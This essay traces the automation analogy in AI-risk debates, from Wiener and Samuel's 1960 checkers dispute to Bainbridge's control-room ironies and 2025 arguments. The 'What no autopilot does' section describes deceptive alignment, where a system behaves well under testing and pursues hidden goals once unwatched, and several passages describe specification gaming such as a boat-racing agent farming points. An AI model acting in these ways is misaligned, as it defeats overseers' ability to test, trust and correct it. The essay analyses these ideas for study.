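# The automation analogy in arguments about AI risk, from Norbert Wiener to 2026

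## What the automation analogy claims

The automation analogy is the argument that artificial intelligence will fail in the same ways as earlier automatic machines, or that engineers can make it safe by the same methods. Those machines are mostly game-playing programs, industrial control rooms and aircraft autopilots. Writers have made the comparison since at least 1960 and have drawn contradictory conclusions from it. Some conclude that powerful machines are dangerous because they follow instructions too exactly. Others conclude that AI is one more technology that engineers, regulators and operators will learn to handle. A third group thinks the comparison is misleading because they expect advanced AI to resist correction, which earlier machines did not do.

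### Automation and the people who watch it

Automation is machinery or software that carries out a task a person used to do, within authority that people have given it. The first half of that definition is standard. *Automation*, a chapter of design rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2003, defines the term as any device or system that independently accomplishes a function a human used to carry out. A textbook chapter on human-computer interaction, also called *Automation*, defines it more broadly to include partial automation and functions that a person could conceivably perform, even if nobody ever did. Most current AI counts as automation under the broader definition, so definitions alone cannot settle the dispute over the analogy.

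The second half, about authority, matters more. The FAA requires designers to keep the user in command because the user is responsible for the task and automation sometimes fails. It also asks for a way to override the machine, except when the user has too little time to decide. This exception takes up half a sentence in the rules, but it is much more important in arguments about AI, because it would always apply to a system that always acted faster than its supervisor.

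Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and why the combination fails. It grew out of work on wartime cockpits and the layout of dials and knobs. Researchers later treated the person and the machine as a single loop, in which each reacts to the other, and then computers became able to run the loop by themselves. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop where nine specialists tried to work out what was left for the person to do.

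Sheridan and Hennessy used the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a machine does the task and a person watches, redirects it or takes over. In the strict sense, an operator sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments, while a computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. Airline crews and power station operators work this way. Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledged that designers were beginners at building such systems, and that government and industry seemed bound to adopt them whether or not the designers were ready. They also pointed out that supervisory control takes manual work away from people but depends on human decisions and is vulnerable to mistakes in them.

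An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers or users want, and misaligned when it pursues something else. Alignment is also the name of the research that tries to make systems aligned. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes misalignment from misuse and accidents. Unlike misuse, misalignment does not require a person with bad intentions. Unlike a system that has an accident, a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what people intended. Other writers use the word more broadly, for a system that has learned a goal in training that nobody stated. Much of the disagreement over the analogy is about whether this broader kind of misalignment will occur.

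### A warning, a diagnosis and a reassurance

The warning is that machines do what people told them to do, which may not be what people meant. This is usually called literal-mindedness. Designers cannot fully specify the outcome they want, so they write down a stand-in that usually goes along with it. The machine then searches for whatever scores best on the stand-in. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find a result that scores well but that the designers would never have accepted. AI researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. In a well-known example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game circled one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, and never headed for the finish line.

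Norbert Wiener gave the warning its classic form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Citations that give only his surname are easy to mistake for references to Earl Wiener, an aviation psychologist whose work in the 1980s on what pilots ask about their automation ("What is it doing now?") belongs to a different use of the analogy.

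Earl Wiener's subject was the diagnosis that accidents with automatic machines come from poor coordination between the machine and its operator. Woods and Sarter (1998) argue in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that the crew and the automation are one team, which can fail even when neither member has broken down. They reject the two usual explanations for a crash, human error and too much automation, because both involve separating the crew from the equipment and looking for which one broke.

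A typical failure of the team is an automation surprise, in which operators do not expect what an automated system does or fails to do. It starts when an aircraft's crew are wrong about what the automation's settings will make it do. Crews mostly discover the error from the aircraft's behaviour rather than their displays, and by then they may have little time to recover.

The diagnosis affects how people read accident statistics. According to accident analyses, breakdowns in human performance contribute to about 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps. Some people in the industry see this as evidence for taking decisions away from pilots. Woods and Sarter see it as a reason to ask what in the equipment, training and organisation leads competent people into predictable mistakes. They also report that designers confronted with such accidents tend to reply that the system "performed as designed".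 Designers mean this as a defence, but to someone worried about misalignment it is a fair description of the danger.

Used as reassurance, the automation analogy claims that AI failures are ordinary failures and that ordinary engineering will fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this, using examples of earlier machines throughout. Where a job needs more speed than people have, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, was followed by new curbs on trading. Many of the methods they recommend come from system safety, the engineering practice that looks for the causes of accidents in the design and control of a whole system. These methods include fail-safes, which put a system into a safe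 state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply directly to the warning. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done unimportant work reliably, so they would never let a machine that takes instructions too literally make decisions that could do great harm.

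The diagnosis and the reassurance both come from engineering practice, but they are in tension. Woods and Sarter agree that aviation is very safe, and they credit much of that to pilots, instructors and airlines who learned to work around clumsy automation, avoided some of its features and passed on cautions about others. On that account, the good record of earlier machines owes a lot to human skill, and the industry was cutting training even as it installed more automation. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already pointed out in 1983 that supervisors of automation cannot be unskilled, since they would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

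This bears on the reassurance because Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They reject having a person approve every action, because either the person starts approving everything without checking or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits. But somebody still has to understand what the monitoring shows. Whether people will keep that understanding is a question for human factors research, and the past success of automation is not enough to answer it.

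### What no autopilot does

People who reject the reassurance can accept nearly all of this about cockpits and reactors but deny that it applies to advanced AI. They claim that such a system may develop goals in training that nobody chose, and may therefore work against the people who try to correct it.

The argument is that training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour, so developers cannot infer a system's goal from its behaviour alone. Whatever the goal, the system will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off or retrains it. A system capable enough to predict its developers' reactions could work this out. It would then do best to behave well while they were testing it and act on its real goal once they could no longer intervene. Writers on AI safety call this deceptive alignment.

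If the argument is right, the reply about the paperclip robot fails. Good behaviour in a minor job is evidence about a machine only if a bad machine would have behaved badly there. An over-literal robot would have behaved badly, because it acts the same whether or not someone is checking. A deceptively aligned system would pass every early test and have an excellent record by the time it was given important work.

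None of the steps is certain. Training might produce a bundle of habits too unstable to count as a goal, or a system might have a goal that gives it little reason to avoid being switched off. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the last step. They grant that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, but they call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI to help detect deception, and protect the things a deceptive system might attack. Both sides accept that AI systems can deceive, but they disagree about whether detection will keep up as the systems become more capable. The record of autopilots provides little evidence on that question.

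An autopilot can oppose its pilot. Woods and Sarter wanted cockpit displays to show when different agents were competing for control of the same flight surface. This may feel like defiance to the pilot, but the autopilot is holding a setting that somebody gave it. It has no representation of the pilot's wish to disconnect it and does not choose its actions to prevent that. Supervisory control takes this for granted. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that such a system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set its subgoals. Norbert Wiener had already rejected the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they made in 1960, but mainly because of the machine's speed, not because it might have a hidden goal.

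### Where a thermostat can go wrong

Since the same accident can serve the warning, the diagnosis or the reassurance, it helps to put the same questions to every case:

- Did the stated purpose fail, so that the machine did what people specified and they had specified the wrong thing?
- Did the machine's picture of the world fail, so that it acted on a situation that did not exist?
- Did the human supervision fail, so that people who could have stepped in did not know they should, or did not know how?
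- Who drew which conclusion from it?

A household thermostat shows how the failures differ. The family sets it to 20 degrees, and it runs the boiler whenever its sensor reads below 20.

Suppose a thermostat's sensor is beside a draughty front door. It reads 17 while the bedrooms climb to 25, and the boiler keeps running. The family chose the right temperature and the thermostat compares it correctly with the reading, but the reading doesn't reflect the temperature in the rest of the house. For larger systems, the FAA usefully distinguishes between inaccurate input data and a faulty algorithm for combining the data. Its example is software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, which can go wrong because a radar sent bad data or because the calculation mishandled good data. In both cases the system acts on false information, but the repair is different.

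Now an electrician moves the sensor to the living room, where it reads correctly. The family goes away for two weeks in January, and the boiler keeps the empty house at 20 degrees throughout. They wanted to be comfortable at home without wasting money, but they entered only a temperature. A better sensor would not have saved them anything. The failure is in the stated purpose, and it is a clear example of literal-mindedness.

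The third failure involves a programmable thermostat. On many models, turning the dial changes the temperature only until the next scheduled period begins. Someone turns it up one evening, believes the change is permanent, and wakes in a cold house. The sensor was accurate, and the person knew what temperature they wanted and would have set it correctly if they had understood which mode the device was in. Woods and Sarter call the cockpit version a mode error, and observe that it requires both a user who loses track of the current mode and a system that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode.

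Real cases mix these. In the house with the draughty door, a resident who could see the sensor's reading on the display would have noticed the problem, so supervision failed there as well. After almost any accident, somebody can say that a person should have noticed, so failed supervision is an easy explanation to overuse. The boundary between supervision and purpose is also blurred. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) counts planning the operation and programming the computer as parts of human supervision, and on that view the family's January heating bill is partly a supervision failure. Woods and Sarter held that accidents always have several contributors, each necessary but sufficient only together. A writer who wants to draw a particular moral can usually find a true contributor that supports it.

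Applied to the thermostat, the warning is that people should think harder about the temperature they set before leaving for the holiday. The diagnosis is that the manufacturer should display the reading and the mode where people can see them. The reassurance is that an electrician needed only half an hour to move the sensor.

The thermostat cannot illustrate the claim about resistance to correction. To do so, it would have to detect that the family was about to call the electrician and falsely display a comfortable 20 degrees so that they left it alone. Evidence for the claim would similarly have to show a system changing its behaviour because correction is coming, when a badly worded instruction, a false reading or a confused operator does not explain the change equally well.

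## Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagree about a checkers program, 1960

On 27 December 1959 Wiener lectured at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and on 6 May 1960 *Science* published an adapted version. His main evidence was a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in the same journal on 16 September 1960. The two agreed about nearly everything the program had done, but Wiener thought it was a reason to worry about automation and Samuel disagreed.

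### How the checkers program learned

Samuel had published a full account of the program the year before, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He chose checkers because its rules are simple but nobody knew a method that guaranteed a win or a draw, so the program had to evaluate positions. It worked through the possible sequences of moves by both sides, at least three moves deep and up to 20 when captures were pending. It then scored the positions it had reached and worked backwards, assuming that it would pick the branch with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. This usually took about 30 seconds a move.

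The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Piece advantage compares the two sides' pieces, counting three for a king and two for an ordinary piece. Each f is a feature, a number that compares the two sides in one respect, and each w is that feature's weight. Mobility, for example, depends on how many squares a side can move to, and center control on how many of eight central squares it occupies. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve. He had adapted many of them loosely from expert play and found a few more or less by accident. He could not work out how to program some of the experts' concepts. He did not tell the program how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was a strength or a weakness.

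The program learned partly by rote. It stored about 53,000 positions with their scores and looked them up in later games, which made it a good opening player and, in Samuel's words, a "better-than-average novice". It also learned by adjusting its weights, the kind of learning that mattered to Wiener.

Nobody had to mark the program's moves as good or bad for this to work. The program saved its score for a position, made a move, received the opponent's reply, and looked ahead again to score the new position. Samuel trusted the later score more because it reflected more of the game. He called the later score minus the earlier one delta. A negative delta meant that the earlier position was probably worse than its score had indicated, so the features that had raised the score were misleading and those that had lowered it were right. A positive delta meant the opposite.

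For each feature the program kept a correlation C, a number between −1 and +1 that recorded how often the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta. After a move it updated the number like this:

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is +1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they did not. N is the number of times the program had used the feature, but Samuel held it at fixed steps between 16 and 256 so that a new feature's C could not change too sharply and recent games always had some effect. If C became negative, the program reversed the sign of the feature.

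Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program scores a position at 300,000, and after the next exchange of moves its look-ahead gives only 200,000, so delta is −100,000. Mobility and center control both have a correlation of 0.20, and the program has used each about 20 times, so N is 16. Mobility had lowered the earlier score, which matches the sign of delta, so its correlation rises to 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.25. Center control had raised the earlier score, so its correlation falls to 0.20 + (−1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.125.

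The program then converts correlations into weights. The feature with the highest correlation gets a weight of 2¹⁸, and every other feature gets a power of 2 with a proportionally smaller exponent. (Samuel words this rule a little differently, but the weights in his appendix, from after 42 games, fit this version.) Suppose the top feature has a correlation of 0.45, which does not change because the feature was zero in this position. Mobility and center control both had correlations of 0.20 before the update, so each had an exponent of 18 × 0.20/0.45 = 8 and a weight of 256. Now mobility has an exponent of 10 and a weight of 1,024, while center control has an exponent of 5 and a weight of 32, so after a single move mobility counts 32 times as much as center control.

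The program practiced by playing against itself, as two players Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After Alpha had lost a set number of games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it wouldn't stay stuck.

The first 28 games were erratic. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them regained it with their signs reversed. Part of the trouble was that when the opponent played badly, the program wrongly rated its own earlier position as good. Samuel corrected for this and a few other faults, and in the first 28 games of the next series Alpha won 18, drew six and lost four. He concluded that with 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to beat the person who had programmed it.

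In 1962 Samuel's checkers program won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer reviewed the game in an account in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He found that Nealey's tournament record did not support IBM's description and that both sides had blundered. Nealey won the rematch. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel acknowledged that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

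### Wiener's argument

Wiener thought that machines could get past some of their designers' limitations, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. Many people took that belief to mean that humans can always step in and change what a machine is doing, so they laughed at the novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener rejected this conclusion too.

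Wiener used the checkers program to show that a machine can surpass its designer. He contrasted a rigid player, which always weighs positions the same way, with a learning player that studies past games and chooses the weights that best fit the wins. (Samuel's program actually learned mostly move by move from delta, the difference between its score for a position and the score it got by looking ahead, but the argument works either way.) After 10 to 20 hours such machines were clearly better than their programmers, and people who had played them reported original tactics and even an original weighting of strategy. Wiener concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". With the words "completely effective", he claims only that the maker can no longer predict or direct every move, which is much weaker than claiming that the maker has lost control.

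Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand every part of any machine they built, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would be useless. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react. He therefore wanted people's understanding of their machines to improve as fast as the machines' performance.

He made the same point with a medical comparison. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because the body sends back no information about its position. Similarly, a supervisor can have a working off switch but no way of knowing when to use it. By 1960, Wiener had described the problem that the human factors researchers later studied.

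Wiener then turned from the machine's speed to its instructions. He used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The broom does what the boy told it to do, but he gave it no stopping point, and he might drown while still searching his master's books for the spell to stop it. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsellable bottles because he learns six months too late that he should have halted production.

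Wiener called the magic in such stories literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener expected the same problem outside fairy tales, wherever two agents foreign to each other work together and one has told the other only part of what it wants.

In all of these stories the instruction is at fault, and the machine or spirit has no false beliefs about the world. The other kind of literal-mindedness is acting correctly for a situation that doesn't exist. It became part of Wiener's legacy mainly through the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who applied his warning to the Boeing 737 MAX. The closest Wiener came to it in 1960 was a remark that the checkers program played the end of the game clumsily because it used the same strategy throughout, even on a nearly empty board where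 that strategy was no longer suitable. Samuel had similarly noticed that after 28 games of adjusting its weights, the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Wiener's most serious example was war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the launch of weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity, and because weapons would change faster than experience built up. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed every interest the country had, including its survival.

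He also compared machines with slaves to make a different argument. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could have both. He imagined clever Greek slaves steering their less intelligent Roman masters instead of carrying out their wishes. He wrote that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines became more capable. Wiener did not separate the danger of a disobedient slave from that of the enchanted broom, which causes a flood because it is too obedient, and this affected how Samuel read him.

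### A wrong purpose that nobody can correct in time

Wiener's argument concludes with his best-known sentence. People usually remember the end of it, which advises them to make sure that they have given a machine the aim they actually want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener gives this advice for machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once started, because the machines act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to step in before the action is complete.

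So the disaster happens only if the machine's purpose is wrong and people cannot interfere in time. A bottle factory with a foolish target is just a nuisance if the owner sees the stock piling up in the first week. People can therefore prevent the disaster either by stating the purpose correctly before they start the machine or by keeping enough information and time to correct it afterwards. Wiener insisted on the correct purpose for cases where people could not correct it later.

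The computer scientist Stuart Russell and other alignment writers later took up the half of Wiener's sentence about purposes, while the half about interference is close to what human factors researchers study. On its own, the half about purposes sounds like a rule for every machine, and hardly any machine could meet it. Most machines with imperfect instructions do no great harm because somebody adjusts them.

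Samuel's program met neither condition. Its purpose was to win at checkers, which is what Samuel wanted. It also stopped after every move until the opponent entered a reply by console switch or punched card, and Samuel could restore an earlier set of weights by hand. The program is good evidence for Wiener's claim that a machine can develop strategies its maker did not foresee, but it doesn't show how often such a machine will have the wrong purpose, or how often people will be too slow to stop it. On those questions Wiener relied on fables and imagined cases, including the factory and the war machine.

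Wiener expected trouble wherever two partners work on very different time scales, whichever is slower. His last example was a scientist, who contributes for a few decades to a process in which 50 years are like a day, and so cannot judge where the work will lead. He concluded that people should not assume that using new powers faster is better.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel denied that any of this followed. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. The genie is presumably the one in the *Arabian Nights* tale that Wiener had retold, who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. Samuel added that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows that he named his opponent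 in making that last claim, with the words "Wiener, to the contrary".

Samuel had to account for his own program doing things he had not told it to do. He answered that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's. They are either intentions the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", by rules the programmer also specified. In his own program, winning would be an intention of the first kind, and giving mobility a weight of 1,024 would be one of the second. He held that a machine does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. He thought anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

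The newspapers turned this into a question of whether machines would take over the world. Freethink shows a 1960 page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Samuel opened *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) by calling the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and argued that many problems which seemed to need human intelligence should in fairness go to machines.

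### The inference that divided them

Both men accepted that the program soon learned to beat Samuel. Their figures for how many hours this took differ, but the difference does not affect the argument. They also agreed that Samuel had supplied the rules, the features and the goal, and that the program had found the weights. Samuel reported that the weights jumped about in the first series, which is better evidence than anything in Wiener's article that the programmer could not have predicted which weights the program would settle on.

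Samuel and Wiener disagreed about what follows if everything a machine does derives from its instructions. Samuel concluded that its behaviour expresses the programmer's intentions. Wiener thought that a programmer can cause a result without wanting or foreseeing it. The bankrupt bottle manufacturer is a good test of the two views. His ruin derives from his own instruction, by rules he approved, and the machine did not malfunction. In Samuel's terms, the unsold bottles would have to count as one of his subsidiary intentions, though he caused the surplus without wanting it.

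Samuel's premise that a machine returns only what people put into it therefore doesn't answer the warning about literal-mindedness. If the premise is true, people have more reason to be careful about what they put in. His reply works better against the passage about slaves, where Wiener's argument depends on the machine having something like a will, an intelligence that would steer its master. The checkers program had shown no sign of one. Wiener invited the reply by using both the broom and the slave as analogies in the same article.

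Samuel himself had described in 1959 how a learning program could pursue the wrong goal. He did not let the program learn the sign of the piece-advantage term. If the sign had been reversed, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. He described the term as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

He described a subtler problem in a footnote. The learning procedure adjusted the scoring so that each position's score would match the score a few moves later. A program could achieve a perfect match by scoring every position according to something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Delta would always be zero, so the program would have nothing to correct, even though its scores had nothing to do with good play. Samuel prevented this in the 1950s by making the piece-advantage term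 compulsory. Researchers would now call the problem specification gaming.

Either man could have cited the footnote in support of his view. Samuel anticipated a wrong purpose and ruled it out simply, with one fixed term, which fits his general view of machines. But the purpose he first thought of, scores that agree with later scores, was not the one he wanted, and the program avoided this problem only because he noticed it.

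Samuel's program was forgiving because he could try again. Several of his early attempts at learning failed because he had not given the program a proper sense of direction, and he fixed them. During part of the second series, a programming error disabled the step in which Beta copied Alpha, but this harmed only his statistics. Wiener's war machine would not allow a second attempt. The analogy between the checkers program and more powerful machines therefore holds only to the extent that people can also test those machines, see what has gone wrong and start over. Neither man offered evidence on whether they can. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor supplied the argument missing from Samuel's case when they argued that organisations test a system on unimportant work first.

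Neither man changed his position much. Wiener returned to religion, machines and unemployment in *God & Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 30 August 1963, and wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer conjectural but a serious problem. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he also discussed Samuel's checkers player in the book. In an interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. Samuel could have agreed with this, since it puts the fault with people. In the same article, Robert Fano of Project MAC, which was building a large shared computer, compared a computer to a knife, which can be a weapon in irresponsible hands but which nobody would ban for that reason.

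### Wiener's earlier view and Samuel's comments of 1981

Wiener had been less worried ten years earlier. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book about cybernetics and society, he wrote that the danger comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". The line still appeals to people who distrust talk of machine takeover. The editor's introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes it with approval.

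Wiener's later paper, "The Future of Automatic Machinery", was milder still. He wrote that the age of the machine could be a time of great prosperity and culture, as long as people kept their primacy over their means of production. He described machines as much less organised and complex than human beings, with no independent will, and their dangers as "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel, who dated the paper's views to 1952, reviewed it in 1981 for P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh.

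That last remark is compatible with the bottle factory, since a machine that pursues a foolish target at full speed embodies someone's stupidity. In 1960 Wiener added the fear that people would not be able to correct the stupidity in time. He also stopped relying on the machine's simplicity. He still expected the brain to be superior at some level for a long time, but he thought it unsafe to say exactly where that level was, and he expected it to keep rising. The learning programs probably prompted the change, since his 1960 argument starts from them.

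Samuel's computer file of 4 March 1981 contains a letter to Masani, some untitled draft passages, and the finished review, headed "Comments by Arthur L. Samuel" (Samuel, 1981). *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), a file he saved a day earlier, has only the titled comments, so these are probably what Masani received. In the letter, Samuel admitted that he found it very hard to write a satisfactory review when he disagreed with Wiener so strongly.

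Samuel's drafts are harsher than his finished comments. In one draft he wrote that people who followed Wiener's point of view were doing science and civilization a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". In another he accused Wiener of taking too much credit for drawing attention to the parallel between brains and computers. He cut both remarks but kept his charge that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In the drafts he supposed that the newest computer chips would have made the obsession much worse. In the finished comments he instead regretted that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

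The evidence for "largely unjustified" is about twenty years in which computers had mostly stored and processed information, the uses Samuel singled out. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who had predicted disaster by 1981, but Wiener's warning applied only to machines that people could not correct in time, which doesn't include a computer doing a file clerk's work. Samuel also conceded that computers had become far more complex than Wiener expected in 1952, but he still called Wiener's conclusion that they had no will of their own valid. Wiener had supported that conclusion by pointing to how simple the machines were, whereas Samuel had held since 1960 that a machine has no will however complicated it becomes.

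## Lisanne Bainbridge's control-room operators, 1983

Norbert Wiener worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to correct them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined why people may fail to correct a machine even when they have several minutes to do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. In it she argued that automating a process can take away the abilities people need to supervise it, and that the more advanced a control system is, the more important its operator may be. Some writers on AI oversight now build on her paper, while others make similar arguments without citing it.

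### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge argued that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems, though designers often regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove him from the system. She could not give figures, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. She also pointed out that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection with little support, because nobody planned them as a sensible job for a person.

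The operator mostly has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it is not working, which requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may have become a novice again. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

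An operator who takes over must also understand how the plant behaves to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault. People build that understanding by acting and seeing the results, and Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have.

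The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They then carried predictions and plans in their heads, rather than a list of readings. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have these.

Monitoring the plant is no easier for operators. In vigilance experiments published in 1950, Mackworth found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarms have failed, and operators do not closely check equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

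Better training and alarms would ease all these problems, but Bainbridge's most serious objection, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", would hold even for a skilled and fully attentive operator. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person. If designers can specify a decision completely, the computer will make it faster, consider more factors and apply more exact criteria than the operator can, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

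### One operator's night shift

These problems make each other worse. In an invented example, Carol ran a chemical reactor by hand for ten years and has spent the last five watching a computer run it. The reaction gives off heat, and the computer keeps the vessel at 80 degrees by adjusting a cooling-water valve.

One night, scale breaks loose and starts to block the cooling pipes, so the computer opens the valve wider to compensate, from 40 per cent to 60 and then to 90. The temperature stays at 80. Every half hour Carol copies the temperature and the valve position into the log, but she doesn't notice that the valve keeps opening wider. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault in this way, by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

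At three in the morning the valve is fully open, the temperature reaches 85 and an alarm sounds. If Carol had been working the valve herself, she would have known for hours that the vessel needed more and more water. Now she knows only that it is getting hotter. Finding the cause in the records would take ten minutes, so she cuts the flow of raw material to slow the reaction. Five years ago she knew how much to cut and how long the effect took to show, but now she cuts too much. The temperature falls to 70, so she increases the flow and it climbs to 90. She can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own corrections. She calls the supervisor, who has not run the reactor by hand for even longer.

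Suppose instead that the computer had cut the flow of raw material by itself at one o'clock, when nothing looked wrong to Carol. It bases the decision on a dozen measurements, which change before she can repeat the calculation. If she overrides it whenever she is puzzled, the plant loses the benefit of the computer, but if she never does, she is not really supervising it.

The purpose in this example was correct, because the company asked for the 80 degrees it wanted. The thermometer was accurate too. The human supervision failed, although Carol did her job about as well as most people would have. An accident report that attributed the failure to operator error could be right about her last ten minutes at the controls, but it would leave out the five years before them.

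### Evidence and remedies

Bainbridge's paper is a review of about 30 works, with no experiment of her own, and the support for its claims is uneven. The claim about vigilance rests on experiments, and several studies of process operators support the contrast between experts and novices. She cites no study showing that manual skills decay, though few people would dispute it. Her evidence for how much operators value their skill is one plant she knew of, where they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Her claim that people cannot check a machine that makes better decisions than they do rests on argument rather than data.

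Bainbridge claimed that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. She did not claim that automated plants are more dangerous than manual ones, and the paper doesn't show this, because the studies it cites on computer assistance had mixed results. In one study, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot.

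Several of her remedies would have helped Carol. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, so the computer should have raised an alarm about the valve's unusual movement. Carol could have run the reactor by hand for a short period each shift. If managers found that idea laughable, Bainbridge said, they had to provide simulator practice. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

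Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

Other remedies make the machine less useful. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed the person can follow, even when a different method would be more efficient. Training is also expensive, and Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems would need the most of it, because their operators so rarely have to step in. A company under pressure to cut costs therefore has reason to refuse both.

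### From the control room to AI

Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, moves people from producing work to checking it. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) takes its title and starting point from Bainbridge and compares older automation research with studies of the new tools. In one study it reviews, programmers using Copilot, which suggests code as they type, failed to complete their tasks more often than programmers using conventional autocomplete, and were no faster when they succeeded. A participant in another study said they understood the generated code less well than if they had written it themselves. Operators have the same difficulty when they take over a plant they haven't been running.

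Simkute and colleagues also found that the tools helped most with easy, repetitive code. Users still had to do the harder work of breaking a large problem into small ones. They now also had to write prompts, deal with interruptions and look for subtle errors. This fits fairly well with Bainbridge's point that automation leaves people the tasks designers can't automate.

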